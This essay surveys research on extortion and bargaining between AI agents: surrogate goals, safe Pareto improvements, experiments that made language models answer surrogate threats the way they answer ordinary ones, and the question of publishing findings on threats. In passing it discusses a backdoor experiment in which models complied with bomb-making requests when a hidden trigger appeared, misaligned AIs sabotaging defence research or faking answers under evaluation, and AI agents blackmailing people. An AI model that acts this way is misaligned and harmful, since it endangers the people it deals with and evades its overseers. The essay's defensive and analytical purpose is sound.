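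Clifton also warns that making commitments more credible could encourage threats and increase the total losses from conflict. Suppose 70% of targets give in to any threat they believe, and the rest never give in. Alice makes no threats while nobody believes her. If a new commitment tool makes her threats believable, she gains 25 per threat on average, so she starts making them. But each time a target refuses, she and the target lose a combined 70. The case for waiting is therefore fairly good for research on commitment tools.

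Alignment isn't sufficient. The agent that decides case by case whether to give in may be sincerely trying to save its owner money, and that makes it exploitable. Its alignment also doesn't change Alice's intentions.

An aligned AI should check with its overseers before doing anything irreversible, but Clifton and colleagues argue that this won't always help, since the AI may have unintentionally corrupted its overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe may have left them unable to intervene. Even in an ordinary case, the threatener can set a deadline too short for consultation, and an overseer who has never thought about threats may give a worse answer than the agent would. Still, a company could require its agents to ask a person before paying large sums, which would give it some protection even if nobody did any more research.

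Alignment does more to prevent an agent from making threats, because an AI that does what its overseers want won't blackmail anyone unless they want it to. Clifton and colleagues set aside conflicts that overseers endorse, which they attribute to human motives. A company whose agents deal with strangers has to consider those conflicts, since a criminal's extortion agent may be perfectly aligned with the criminal.

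Even if alignment fails, developers might still be able to prevent some spite, provided they act before the AI learns to behave well merely to get through training. They wouldn't have to predict exactly which goal it will end up with. Clifton and colleagues imagine two AIs that compete for human approval, with overseers repeatedly selecting the higher scorer. Each AI may come to want to spoil whatever earns the other approval, and dropping the competition removes that pressure. This work couldn't wait for AI systems that can be trusted to do it, because if alignment fails, developers may never have any. It would make an AI less inclined to threaten others but wouldn't teach it how to respond to threats.

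Even people who want to postpone most research on threats and blackmail may need some of it done now. Clifton proposes a manual on which reasoning about commitments the overseers of early AGIs should encourage, and which they should discourage or prevent altogether. Someone has to study the subject well enough to decide which reasoning belongs in each group. The manual could be written without solving bargaining, because it would only have to keep the first aligned AIs from making catastrophic commitments before they have thought the matter through.

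### Commitments that close off later solutions

In his reply to the commenter, DiGiovanni also worried that people would make bad decisions about commitments and build those decisions into early AGIs, for example by training an AI to insist on fair terms without adding other safeguards. He also thought that if researchers postponed every question, developers wouldn't know how cautious to be about deploying well-aligned AIs.

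The Center on Long-Term Risk built its 2026 agenda, which DiGiovanni also wrote, around this concern. The agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that benefit every party. The Center expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but isn't certain, because AIs or people might first do something that rules them out, which it calls lock-out.

Its first example of a dangerous commitment involves two AIs that want the same resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. If both do this before they can check, the demands add up to 120%.

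The Center doesn't give payoffs, but a few invented ones show why sensible AIs might take the risk. Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither AI binds its successor, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, they fight and end up with 20 each. An AI that thinks the other will bind its successor with probability *b* expects

60 − 40*b* if it binds its own successor, and 50 − 10*b* if it doesn't.

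Binding is better if *b* is below one third. If each AI puts this probability at a quarter, both will bind, and both will get 20.

Each AI could try to solve this with an escape clause, promising to withdraw its demand if the other turned out to have made an incompatible one. But both may prefer to leave the clause out, because each may fear that the other will see it and exploit it by demanding more.

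Threats can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Alice has bound her agent to carry out a threat and the target has bound its agent to refuse, and neither knew what the other was doing. Alice then loses 10 and the target loses 60, and a trusted AI researcher that becomes available the next day can't undo those losses. However, AIs have to be fairly advanced to bind their successors reliably, and trusted AI researchers may exist by then. The example supports early work only if such commitments become possible before trusted AI researchers exist.

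In the Center's other example, some developers sensibly try to prevent misalignment by strictly prohibiting their AI from changing its values without human approval. Later, a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The surviving AI could still reduce the damage from threats by adopting a surrogate goal, but this would change its values, and nobody is left to approve the change. The developers could have avoided the problem by allowing the AI to adopt a surrogate goal if it couldn't possibly check with humans.

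The Center thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be true, but the exception would also give anyone who wanted to tamper with the AI's values a reason to cut off its contact with people. The scenario is also extreme, and a developer worried about ordinary extortion could reasonably ignore it. The example is more useful as a warning that developers can rule out a protection because they have never heard of it.

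### Protections that may have to come first

An agent adopts a surrogate goal so that threats will target it instead of what the agent originally valued. This may work only if the agent adopts the goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A threatener has to be willing to target the surrogate, and she might not be if it made the agent more stubborn. If the agent adopts the goal before deciding how hard to bargain, it has something to lose from any threat it provokes, so the surrogate gives it no reason to become more stubborn.

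Now suppose a company sets its agent's bargaining policy first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb any threats. The company can tell the agent to demand a lot and never give way, because it will lose nothing when Alice harms the surrogate. Alice can foresee this, so she does better to ignore the surrogate and threaten the company's real interests.

Researchers haven't settled how strict this requirement is. The Center describes a weaker and a stronger version, which apply to safe Pareto improvements in general. Under the weaker version, an agent has to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. Under the stronger version, its demands also have to be the ones it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everybody satisfies the weaker version but fails the stronger one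 if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safe outcome.

The stronger version could make present decisions matter. Someone who expects that in twenty years an AI will protect their property with a surrogate goal might take bigger risks in the meantime, which could give others a reason to reject the arrangement. People could then lose the benefit of surrogate goals long before any AI was ready to do the research. Theorists can investigate whether the stronger version is correct without producing much that would interest an extortionist, so this looks like one of the safer questions to study now.

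Working early could also lead AIs to mistime their commitments. The Center worries that its attempts to prevent lock-out might make AIs delay commitments that would have helped. It is also unsure whether safe Pareto improvements become harder to arrange when one side commits first. If they do, an agent that waits until the other side has committed could lose the chance to arrange one.

### How much AI systems can do now

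In April 2026, the Center published its informal impression that then-current models were "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning" about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. More capable models have appeared since. The Center also reported that models were useful for some conceptual tasks and thought the number of such tasks might soon grow quickly.

A better model would still make mistakes that are hard to find. Researchers can run a program written by a model to see whether it works, but if the model writes a persuasive argument that an agent should concede to some kind of threat, they may have to think for weeks before they notice what is wrong with it. Measurements of how well AI systems write software or run experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much of this work they could take over.

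The Center is developing a benchmark for this purpose. In some tasks, a model must find places where a complicated document confuses different concepts, or tell an important objection from one that only sounds plausible. In others, it must reproduce unpublished results, including by repairing errors in theoretical claims. The Center wants to know which tasks a model can complete alone and where a person should check its work on the others. It also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle mistakes.

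By default, the Center will use the benchmark internally and won't offer it to AI companies as a training target, because it takes seriously the risk of making models better at conceptual reasoning in general. So human researchers can also limit the spread of some of their work, without waiting for an AI to do the research.

In a related project on how models handle commitments, the Center wants to find cases where a model recommends a rash, irreversible commitment or misunderstands what a safe Pareto improvement is. It plans to start by testing models in conversations and then move on to negotiations between agents, possibly in Payne's nuclear simulation. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning*, a guide to the initial research, describes a starting workflow and invites collaborators, so it will probably be some time before the tests show which decisions are safe to leave to a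 model.

Delegating the work also risks sabotage. The Center isn't very worried that a misaligned AI would sabotage research on safe Pareto improvements, because they are supposed to benefit all parties and the AI would have no clear reason to spoil the research. Research on resisting extortion is different, because an AI that might one day want to blackmail people would benefit from a weakness in the defences it had designed. Developers could let an AI run thousands of simulated negotiations or check proofs long before they could safely rely on it to design a policy that protects people from AIs.

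### A break-even rule

A simple rule can show what the decision depends on. Let *r* be the chance that serious threats arrive before trusted AI researchers do, and let *B* be the loss that preparation would avert in that case. Let *H* be the harm that the research could cause, and *k* the chance that this harm would occur anyway, for example because somebody else would make the same discoveries. Working now averts *rB* on average and adds (1 − *k*)*H*, so it is worthwhile if

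*rB* > (1 − *k*)*H*.

The figures below are purely illustrative, and all of them use *r* = 0.3.

| Case | *B* | *H* | *k* | Loss averted | Harm added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm quite likely anyway | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 30 | 25 | Work now |
| Harm unlikely otherwise | 100 | 50 | 0.2 | 30 | 40 | Wait |
| Private tests of a company's own agent | 40 | 5 | 0.2 | 12 | 4 | Work now |
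| Training a model to be a skilled extorter | 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 12 | 50 | Wait |

The first two cases differ only in *k*, and the break-even point lies between them, at *k* = 0.4. The last two show why a single answer shouldn't cover all research on threats. Private tests add so little harm that they may be worthwhile even if they avert much less than a whole research programme would.

The chance *r* depends on the kind of threat. Agents that handle email and money can already receive ordinary threats, so *r* may be close to 1 for those threats. If *r* were 0.9, working now would be better in both of the first two cases. Trusted researchers might well arrive before threats between AIs that can bind their successors. If *r* were only 0.1 for these threats, waiting would be better in both cases.

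Lock-out doesn't fit neatly into the rule, because a bad commitment today can cause losses from threats made after trusted AI researchers are available. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a loss of 100 that early work would have prevented. This adds 15 to the benefit of working now, which raises it from 30 to 45 in the second case and makes working now the better choice. But *B* should be smaller if companies are likely to ignore the research.

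Researchers could also delay the work for a year, rather than until AI can be trusted with it, and spend that year looking for safer methods. In the second case, starting now adds 10 more in harm than it averts. Suppose the year's search halves *H* to 25, and the chance of serious threats arriving during that year is 5%. Starting afterwards then averts 0.25 × 100 = 25 in harm and adds 0.8 × 25 = 20. The delay would be better than either starting at once or leaving everything to AI, but only if somebody used the year to make the research safer.

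## Can agents be protected from threats without being taught to make them?

A company that spent a year looking for safer methods could start with protections that give an agent no practice in making threats. The surrogate goal is probably the best developed of these. It limits the damage when the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, but it doesn't deter threats or make the agent less likely to give in.

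The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea of surrogate goals to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that fears death threats and so decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. If the plan works, an extortionist who would have threatened to kill the agent threatens to make the sphere instead. The agent may still give in, because it now finds the sphere horrifying. But if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the sphere is made and the agent survives.

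Baumann picked something so rare because a surrogate goal shouldn't affect the agent's ordinary decisions. The goal also has to be separate from whatever the agent valued before. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would endanger both that goal and the agent's original one.

### The threat game with a surrogate goal

Suppose Alice threatens a target with a concession rate of 0.5, and she always carries out the threat if the target refuses. Carrying it out inflicts a harm of 60 and costs her 10. The target's developer now makes it respond to a threat by Alice to burn 10 of her own money exactly as it would to the ordinary threat.

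| | Ordinary threat | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Target concedes | Alice +40, target −40 | Alice +40, target −40 |
| Target refuses | Alice −10, target −60 | Alice −10, target 0 |
| Average at a concession rate of 0.5 | Alice +15, target −50 | Alice +15, target −20 |

Alice's expected gain stays at 15, because she loses as much by burning 10 as by doing the harm. The target's expected loss falls from 50 to 20. The remaining 20 comes from the times it gives in, which a surrogate goal doesn't change.

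With the numbers exactly equal, Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making it slightly cheaper for her. If she has to burn only 9, she expects to gain 15.5, and both sides do better than before. This change also lowers her threshold from 0.2 to 9/49, or about 0.18, so she would threaten a few targets that she would otherwise have left alone. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention the option of having the agent give in a little less often to ordinary threats.

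### Agreeing without predicting the outcome

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer formalised in 2022. The improvement is "safe" because the parties can accept it without agreeing on what would happen without it.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two drivers who both dare get −9 each, and two who both swerve get 3 each. If only one dares, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. They could agree to toss a coin over who swerves, which would give each an average of 3. But a driver who thinks the other will swerve expects to get 5 by daring, so he will turn the offer down. If both drivers are this confident, no deal will look good to both, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

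Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players first commit to a symbolic version of the game, called a token game. Each player privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", they reveal their answers at the same time, and the answers determine what they do in the real game.

| Answers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
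| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the strategic problem is the same. A driver who would have dared in the original game should write "dare". Whatever the two drivers would have done, neither ends up worse off and at least one is better off.

The improvement in this example comes from an extra move available to the second driver. He can concede outright, which gives him 0 and the other driver 8. He would never do this on his own, since swerving is always better for him. But the total of 8 is more than the drivers can otherwise get between them, so they commit to using that move and sharing the proceeds through a side payment. If both write "dare", they let chance decide between a real collision and both swerving. They have to collide 5/12 of the time to reach the average of −2, so the arrangement makes collisions rarer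 but doesn't eliminate them.

In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that token games with side payments produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a different method, renegotiation, in which agents keep their original strategies but replace a bad outcome with a better one if those strategies clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but when the demands clash they fight for control without the device. Against an opponent who doesn't take part, each agent follows its original strategy.

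### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model could treat two such different threats alike. GPT-4 drafted most of the material for their 101 scenarios, and the researchers filtered and corrected it. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, who runs a restaurant, buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost.

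The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals, asked the model to adopt one, and gave examples of how to tell different threats apart. In the second method, the model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten message. Each step took place in a fresh context, so when the model decided whether to give in, it saw only an ordinary threat and couldn't reason that nobody would really get hurt. The third method was the same, except that it used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

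The fourth method was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the whole task. The researchers collected answers to ordinary threats and trained the model to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. In two of the three main variants, the training answers never mentioned surrogate goals or burning money. The method worked surprisingly well, even though this mismatch could have confused the model. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own answers than from the more capable GPT-4's.

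To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared its rate of giving in to the ordinary threat before any changes with its rate for the surrogate threat afterwards, and averaged the squared difference over the scenarios. A true average of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about three percentage points. With only 20 samples per scenario, chance alone would produce an average squared difference of 0.025 if both true rates were 0.5. The researchers corrected for this noise, which is why some of their estimates are below zero.

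A perfect score on this measure doesn't mean a model bargains well. An agent that gave in to every threat, ordinary or surrogate, would score perfectly.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning although nobody had made a threat. They didn't want an agent that would, for instance, waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To make the test harder, they included scenarios that used the word "threat" in another sense, such as a bush fire threatening a house full of cash. The main results were as follows:

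| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering immediately | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10% |
| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning on the whole task | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |

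The three-step method did best overall because it had the fewest side effects. If the model finds no surrogate threat in the first step, it answers the original message as it would have without a surrogate goal. Neither the three-step method nor fine-tuning had much effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it more often refused to answer, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same.

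GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting in the three-step method, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models tested are old, so their exact error rates are weak evidence about current agents. Newer models may well be better at recognising and rewriting threats, but they may also refuse more often.

Even a small mismatch could matter. Suppose an agent gives in to ordinary threats 50% of the time and to surrogate threats 47% of the time. Alice expects to gain 15 from the ordinary threat but only 13.5 from the surrogate threat to burn 10, so she makes the ordinary one. To make her prefer the surrogate threat, the developer would have to let her burn about 7 instead. The developer therefore needs to know both the size and the direction of the error, and squaring the difference removes the direction.

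Real threats are also more complicated than those in the experiment, where the model could only give in or refuse. If a rival threatens to run negative advertisements, a company can plan positive ones in response, but it is unclear what response would match a threat to burn money. A threat may also involve a third party who wouldn't care about the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

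### Does this research create the hazard it is meant to avoid?

Most of the experiment taught models how to respond to threats without giving them practice in making any. The exception is the rewriting step, where a model that turns "we will burn $100" into "we will spend $100 spreading rumours about you" is writing a working threat. The researchers fine-tuned a model to do this using 71 of their scenarios. This may be why GPT-3.5 so often refused, though the paper doesn't give a reason.

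The risk seems small. The rewritten threat goes only to another copy of the agent, and a company could keep the rewriting model away from its customers. It could also skip the extra training, since the three-step method worked well without it. GPT-4 could already write threats before the researchers asked it for scenarios, so the experiment didn't teach it how. An extortionist wouldn't learn much from ScamCo either.

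I am more worried about what a surrogate goal would reveal to Alice. She has to believe that the agent will take the new threat as seriously as the old one. If the developer proves this by letting her test the agent, she may also discover that its concession rate is 0.5, when she had assumed it was too low to make threats worthwhile. The developer could avoid this by proving only that the agent concedes to both threats at the same rate. The three-step method makes that easier, because an auditor could confirm that the same model answers both threats without telling Alice how often it gives in.

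A surrogate goal could also increase the number of people able to threaten the agent, because far more people can burn money than can ruin a restaurant's reputation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's definition deals with this by comparing a surrogate threat with an equally credible threat against the original goal. An agent that followed it would ignore a stranger who threatened to burn $100 but had no way of hurting David. In the ScamCo scenario, David knows roughly what it would cost the company to spread the rumours, but an agent that receives an anonymous email might not know whether the sender could do any damage.

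The theoretical work has a different problem, because it relies on commitments. Players in a token game must commit to acting on what they have written down. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments whose fulfilment others can verify afterwards. A general tool for making such commitments would probably help extortionists too. Publishing the mathematics is much less dangerous than building the tool, and a tool that only certified how a target responds to threats would be safer than one that could enforce any promise.

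### Will threateners go along with it?

Alice's belief about the agent's goals matters more than the goals themselves. Baumann points out that an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal has reason to hide it, since others can use the goal against the agent. He therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann also notes that it is hard to tell whether an agent has a surrogate goal. People mostly infer what an agent values from what it does. If it keeps avoiding death, they conclude that it wants to live. But a good surrogate goal has no effect on ordinary behaviour. An agent that did perfectly on the 1,216 scenarios without threats would look exactly like an agent with no surrogate goal. An agent could show its surrogate goal by spending resources to prevent money from being burned, but that would be wasteful. Baumann hopes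 that developers can instead build AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone.

If Alice doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, or has never heard of it, she makes the ordinary threat and the target expects to lose 50. Baumann notes that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, because the agent still cares about what it cared about before. But this holds only if the agent's response to ordinary threats stays the same. Suppose the developer cuts the concession rate for ordinary threats to 0.15 so that Alice prefers to burn money. If she hasn't heard of the surrogate goal or the cut and makes the ordinary threat, the target expects to lose 57.

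Alice may also have private reasons to ignore a surrogate goal, even if she believes the agent has it. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much she would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to her reputation. Suppose the developer thinks Alice would lose 10 by doing the harm, but she would really lose only 7. She expects to gain 16.5 from the ordinary threat and 15 from threatening to burn 10, so the surrogate goal fails because she prefers the ordinary threat.

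The developer could reduce the amount the threatener has to burn to 7, but that would lower the threshold to 7/47, or about 0.15, for every other threatener too. Someone whose cost of doing the harm really is 10 would not have threatened a target with a concession rate of 0.17, but now she has a reason to. The target's expected loss rises from 0 to 6.8. Baumann accepts that developers face a trade-off between deflecting more threats and preserving the agent's bargaining position.

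The law can also make one threat more costly than the other. Spreading false rumours might get ScamCo sued, while burning its own money probably won't. If ScamCo had to burn only as much as the rumours cost to spread, extortion would be more attractive than it was without the surrogate. The amount burned should therefore include the expected legal costs of spreading rumours, which the developer can only estimate. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate similar enough to the original goal that the two threats become easier or harder together.

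### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

People may take bigger risks once they are insured, and the Center on Long-Term Risk worries that agents will do the same if a safe Pareto improvement makes conflict less harmful.

Suppose an agent is bargaining over a prize worth 100. It can demand 50, which the other side will accept, or 80, which the other side will accept half the time. If a refusal leads to a war that leaves the agent with −50, demanding 80 is worth 15 on average, so the agent demands 50. Now suppose both sides have agreed to replace the war with a settlement that gives the agent 30. Demanding 80 is then worth 55 on average, so the agent demands 80. The other side would have got 50 without the agreement and may now have to choose between 20 and the settlement, so it has good reason not to sign.

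This is less of a problem for threats like Alice's. She still loses 10 if the target refuses, so she has no new reason to demand more. The Center expects her demands to rise very slightly at most, in proportion to any discount the target gives her for using the surrogate. But the surrogate works only if the target doesn't become more stubborn, so the agent has to keep giving in half the time to threats that can't hurt its owner. I suspect many owners would find this hard to accept, particularly just after losing 40 to someone who only threatened to burn her own money.

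*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* sets out assumptions under which every agent would individually choose to join a two-sided agreement that leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. One assumption, roughly, is that an agent doesn't expect opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who join.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this may be wrong. An opponent might push harder against any agent known to use safe Pareto improvements, without looking closely at its strategy. The Center also says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional looks like an easy fix, but the Center hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

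### Why not simply refuse?

Oesterheld sees what he calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. An agent may do better with a surrogate goal than by default, but this doesn't show that it is the agent's best option. In the threat game, the surrogate reduces the target's loss from 50 to 20. But if the target could credibly commit to giving in less than 20% of the time, Alice would not threaten it and it would lose nothing.

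One reply is to look for an improvement that helps an agent whatever strategy it starts with, including refusing threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes renegotiation as an attempt to do this. Oesterheld has discussed splitting the decision in two, so that an agent adopts a surrogate goal first and only then considers other commitments. Suppose the agent then chooses to always refuse threats, and 30% of threateners go ahead regardless. Without a surrogate goal, it would lose 18 on average. If the surrogate goal is slightly easier to threaten, and those threateners believe the agent has it, the agent loses nothing.

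Baumann gives another reason to adopt a surrogate goal before committing to refuse threats. Such a commitment leaves threateners worse off, so they may punish the target to discourage others from making one, and the punishment would fall on something the target really values. They have much less reason to punish a target for adopting a surrogate goal, since that leaves them no worse off. If the target adopts the surrogate goal first, any punishment that its later commitments provoke may fall on the surrogate instead.

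The gap matters less to a developer who can't make a policy of refusal credible. That developer can't avoid a loss altogether, and losing 20 is still much better than losing 50.

Yudkowsky, who came up with a similar idea independently, objected that the modified agent would go on to change its own goals. Once it cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new values, although he isn't sure how. A ban on all changes might also block improvements nobody has thought of yet.

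More simply, the agent may not need a new goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that it only needs a policy of giving in to surrogate threats as often as to equivalent ordinary ones. The three-step method comes close to this, because the model that decides whether to give in is never told that the original threat was about burning money. It has no new value that it might try to protect or delete.

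### Testing for particular mistakes

The Center on Long-Term Risk's planned tests of how models reason about commitments are a more modest form of protection. They cover only clear errors and aren't meant to change how hard a model bargains. They should catch rash commitments and simple misunderstandings. They should also catch a model that is sure of the answer to a question that experts dispute, or that doesn't look up alternatives before an important decision when it has the time and tools to do so.

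In Alice's game, a model might reject a surrogate goal because it thinks Alice could threaten the goal without losing anything. That is a mistake, because she would have to burn 10. A model might also reject the goal because it doubts that Alice would believe the goal is real. That could be right, so a good test shouldn't count it as a failure.

The Center prefers such narrow tests partly because broader changes to bargaining behaviour could backfire. Training an agent to be more accommodating might raise its concession rate from 0.1 to 0.3, which would make the agent worth threatening. Training it to be tougher could lead it into conflicts with other tough agents. Correcting an error about what Alice has to pay is much less likely to do either, though it could still change the agent's decisions in unintended ways.

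A model learns nothing lasting about threats from these tests. The Center also wants to see whether models do better with explanatory material in their prompts, but they would normally lose this knowledge when the conversation ended. Training would have a more permanent effect, and the Center has considered suggesting that AI companies add good material on safe Pareto improvements to their training data. A model trained on this material would read about threats mostly while learning how to make them less destructive. But the material would also have to explain credible commitments, and a model could use that part to coerce others.

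### Making models less spiteful

Developers could also try to keep an AI from wanting to hurt anyone. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden lists the absence of spite among the traits worth having even in an AI that developers had failed to align. He thinks it plausible that spite is more likely to develop when an AI trains only on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained this way with models that also play games in which both sides can gain.

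Finnveden doubts that fine-tuning would be enough. It can teach a model to behave well in situations developers can set up, but they can't easily recreate a future where humans have lost control. He suspects that fine-tuning sometimes produces a shallow fix that works only in the cases developers can test. If a larger change, such as different pretraining data, made a model less spiteful, the effect might be more likely to last. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the least spiteful one, though a model that knew what they were looking for might fake its answers.

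In *Plan B*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Julian Stastny (2025) reported an experiment with a similar motive. Stastny was then working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which wanted to prevent misaligned AIs from having spiteful or sadistic goals. The experiment, though, was about dangerous instructions. The researchers first trained models to help with requests such as how to make a bomb whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and to refuse otherwise. They then tried to make the hidden behaviour less harmful without using the trigger.

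Ordinary refusal training barely changed how the models responded to the trigger. Training them to prefer refusing over giving a useless answer, and a useless answer over a useful one, worked better. The models still often complied when the trigger was present, but far more of their answers were useless, although some were still dangerous. The models also became slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests in general, though almost never in a useful way. Stastny wanted AI companies to test thoroughly for such side effects before using the method.

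He was unsure whether the result showed that developers can make a misaligned model less dangerous without fully aligning it, or was just an early version of a better alignment technique. He mentioned reducing spite between agents as a possible next experiment, but had no plans to run it himself.

Applying the same method to extortion would mean teaching a model to rank honest bargaining above empty bluffs, and empty bluffs above effective threats. The training data would have to include effective threats, labelled as the worst option. The model would learn not to choose them, but it might also learn what makes them effective. Someone who later removed the preference, or found a way around it, could end up with a model that is better at extortion than the original.

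Finnveden's comparison needs no examples of threats, but acting on it could teach agents to make them. In a two-player zero-sum game, anything that hurts one player benefits the other, so neither can threaten to do something that would hurt both. Such threats are possible in games where both sides can gain, so a developer who switched to these games to prevent spite would also give the agents their first chance to discover that extortion works. Fully cooperative games, in which the players share every reward, would avoid this, but an agent trained only on them would learn little about dealing with someone like Alice.

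## Should findings about threats be published?

Anyone who tests whether zero-sum games make agents spiteful, as Finnveden suggested, must decide whom to tell about the results. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) already faces this decision. According to its annual review, it had investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which the players' gains always add up to the same total, makes a model spiteful in general, but had not yet published the results. They could help a developer avoid creating a spiteful agent by accident, but could also help someone create one deliberately.

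### Who reads a finding

A published finding about threats can reach people who might commit extortion, developers who could defend against it, and future models that train on the text.

An extortionist gains most from specific results. She would learn little from a general account of commitment that she couldn't find in Schelling, but she could use a table of concession rates to choose which agents to threaten, and a list of successful wordings would save her from testing them. Oesterheld and colleagues published the prompts from their experiments and explained how they generated their threat scenarios. Publishing these details probably helps an extortionist very little, because the threats are ordinary and the models are old.

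Developers sometimes want potential threateners to read a finding, because surrogate goals and policies of refusing threats work only if threateners know about them. Hiding research on these defences would make them harder to use.

Publication gives developers a warning and sometimes a remedy, such as instructing their agents not to give in to pointless threats. It is also the easiest way to reach small companies that deploy agents but do no research of their own.

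Future models trained on published findings may become more inclined to make threats, as well as learning how. Reports of AI agents blackmailing people are probably the most harmful to train on, while reports of agents deciding against it might even make models less likely to blackmail.

### The case for talking openly

*ASI Already Knows About Torture* defends open discussion of a much more extreme subject, threats to cause astronomical suffering. It argues that such threats are ineffective. If someone threatened the president of the United States with the torture of vast numbers of simulated beings, the president would think that person was crazy and ignore the threat. Anyone willing to make such a threat could more easily go after the target's family, career or reputation.

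That seems right about people, but AI agents may have different weaknesses. Some language models gave in to threats that no sensible person would take seriously, so a threat too strange to work on a president might still work on an AI purchasing agent. The argument is also no reason to be relaxed about research on blackmail by email, which is the kind of ordinary threat that works.

The post also argues that a superintelligence won't need our help to think of threats. It will be far more capable than we are, and it will have read the whole internet, including accounts of drug cartels and authoritarian governments threatening people's families.

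The post also argues that a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve a complex problem, and that the stakes are too high to rely on the judgement of a few researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's recent experience supports this. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that very limited capacity is holding back the organisation's work on safe Pareto improvements, and that it has started a programme on the fundamentals to bring in more people. Keeping the subject secret would make it hard to recruit them.

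One commenter thought these arguments had some merit but was unsure whether more openness would do good or harm overall, and recommended roughly the current level of caution. The commenter also objected to the post itself as a unilateral act, because it publicly urged people to treat a possible hazard more casually and everyone would have to live with the consequences if the writer was wrong. The commenter advised discussing the matter privately with people who are more worried, then finding out how widely opinions differ. The post's author replied that they had already spoken to a number of people and heard nothing that changed their mind.

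The commenter added that public debate may be biased towards openness, because people who think an idea is dangerous won't explain the danger in public. This is also a problem for the cautious side, because outsiders can't tell whether its unpublished arguments are any good.

### Would somebody else find it anyway?

Much of the case for openness depends on the assumption that extortionists and AI systems will soon work out a finding for themselves, in which case keeping it secret achieves little. How plausible that is depends on who is trying to make the discovery.

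A small model is unlikely to invent a new way of making a threat credible, but it might copy one from its training data or a user's prompt. Nonlinear, a group that starts projects meant to improve the long-term future, gives a similar warning about unsophisticated people in its notes on information hazards. A typical criminal or terrorist may miss a fairly simple idea but still pick it up from someone else. People could have poisoned Tylenol capsules for years, but a spate of poisonings began only after the method was publicized. Publication probably makes the most difference to actors like these, and ordinary extortion takes little skill.

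Current models like those in Payne's nuclear simulation already know the general theory of commitment, so withholding it from them would achieve almost nothing. Withholding experimental results could achieve more, because nobody can deduce from theory that a particular agent gives in to threats 30% of the time. A current model could probably estimate that rate by sending the agent a few dozen threats, but this would take some effort and might alert the agent's developer. If the rate were published, the model wouldn't need to run this test.

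A superintelligence would presumably rediscover any general idea about threats, so withholding general findings would do little to limit what it knows. But reading those findings may also affect what it is inclined to do.

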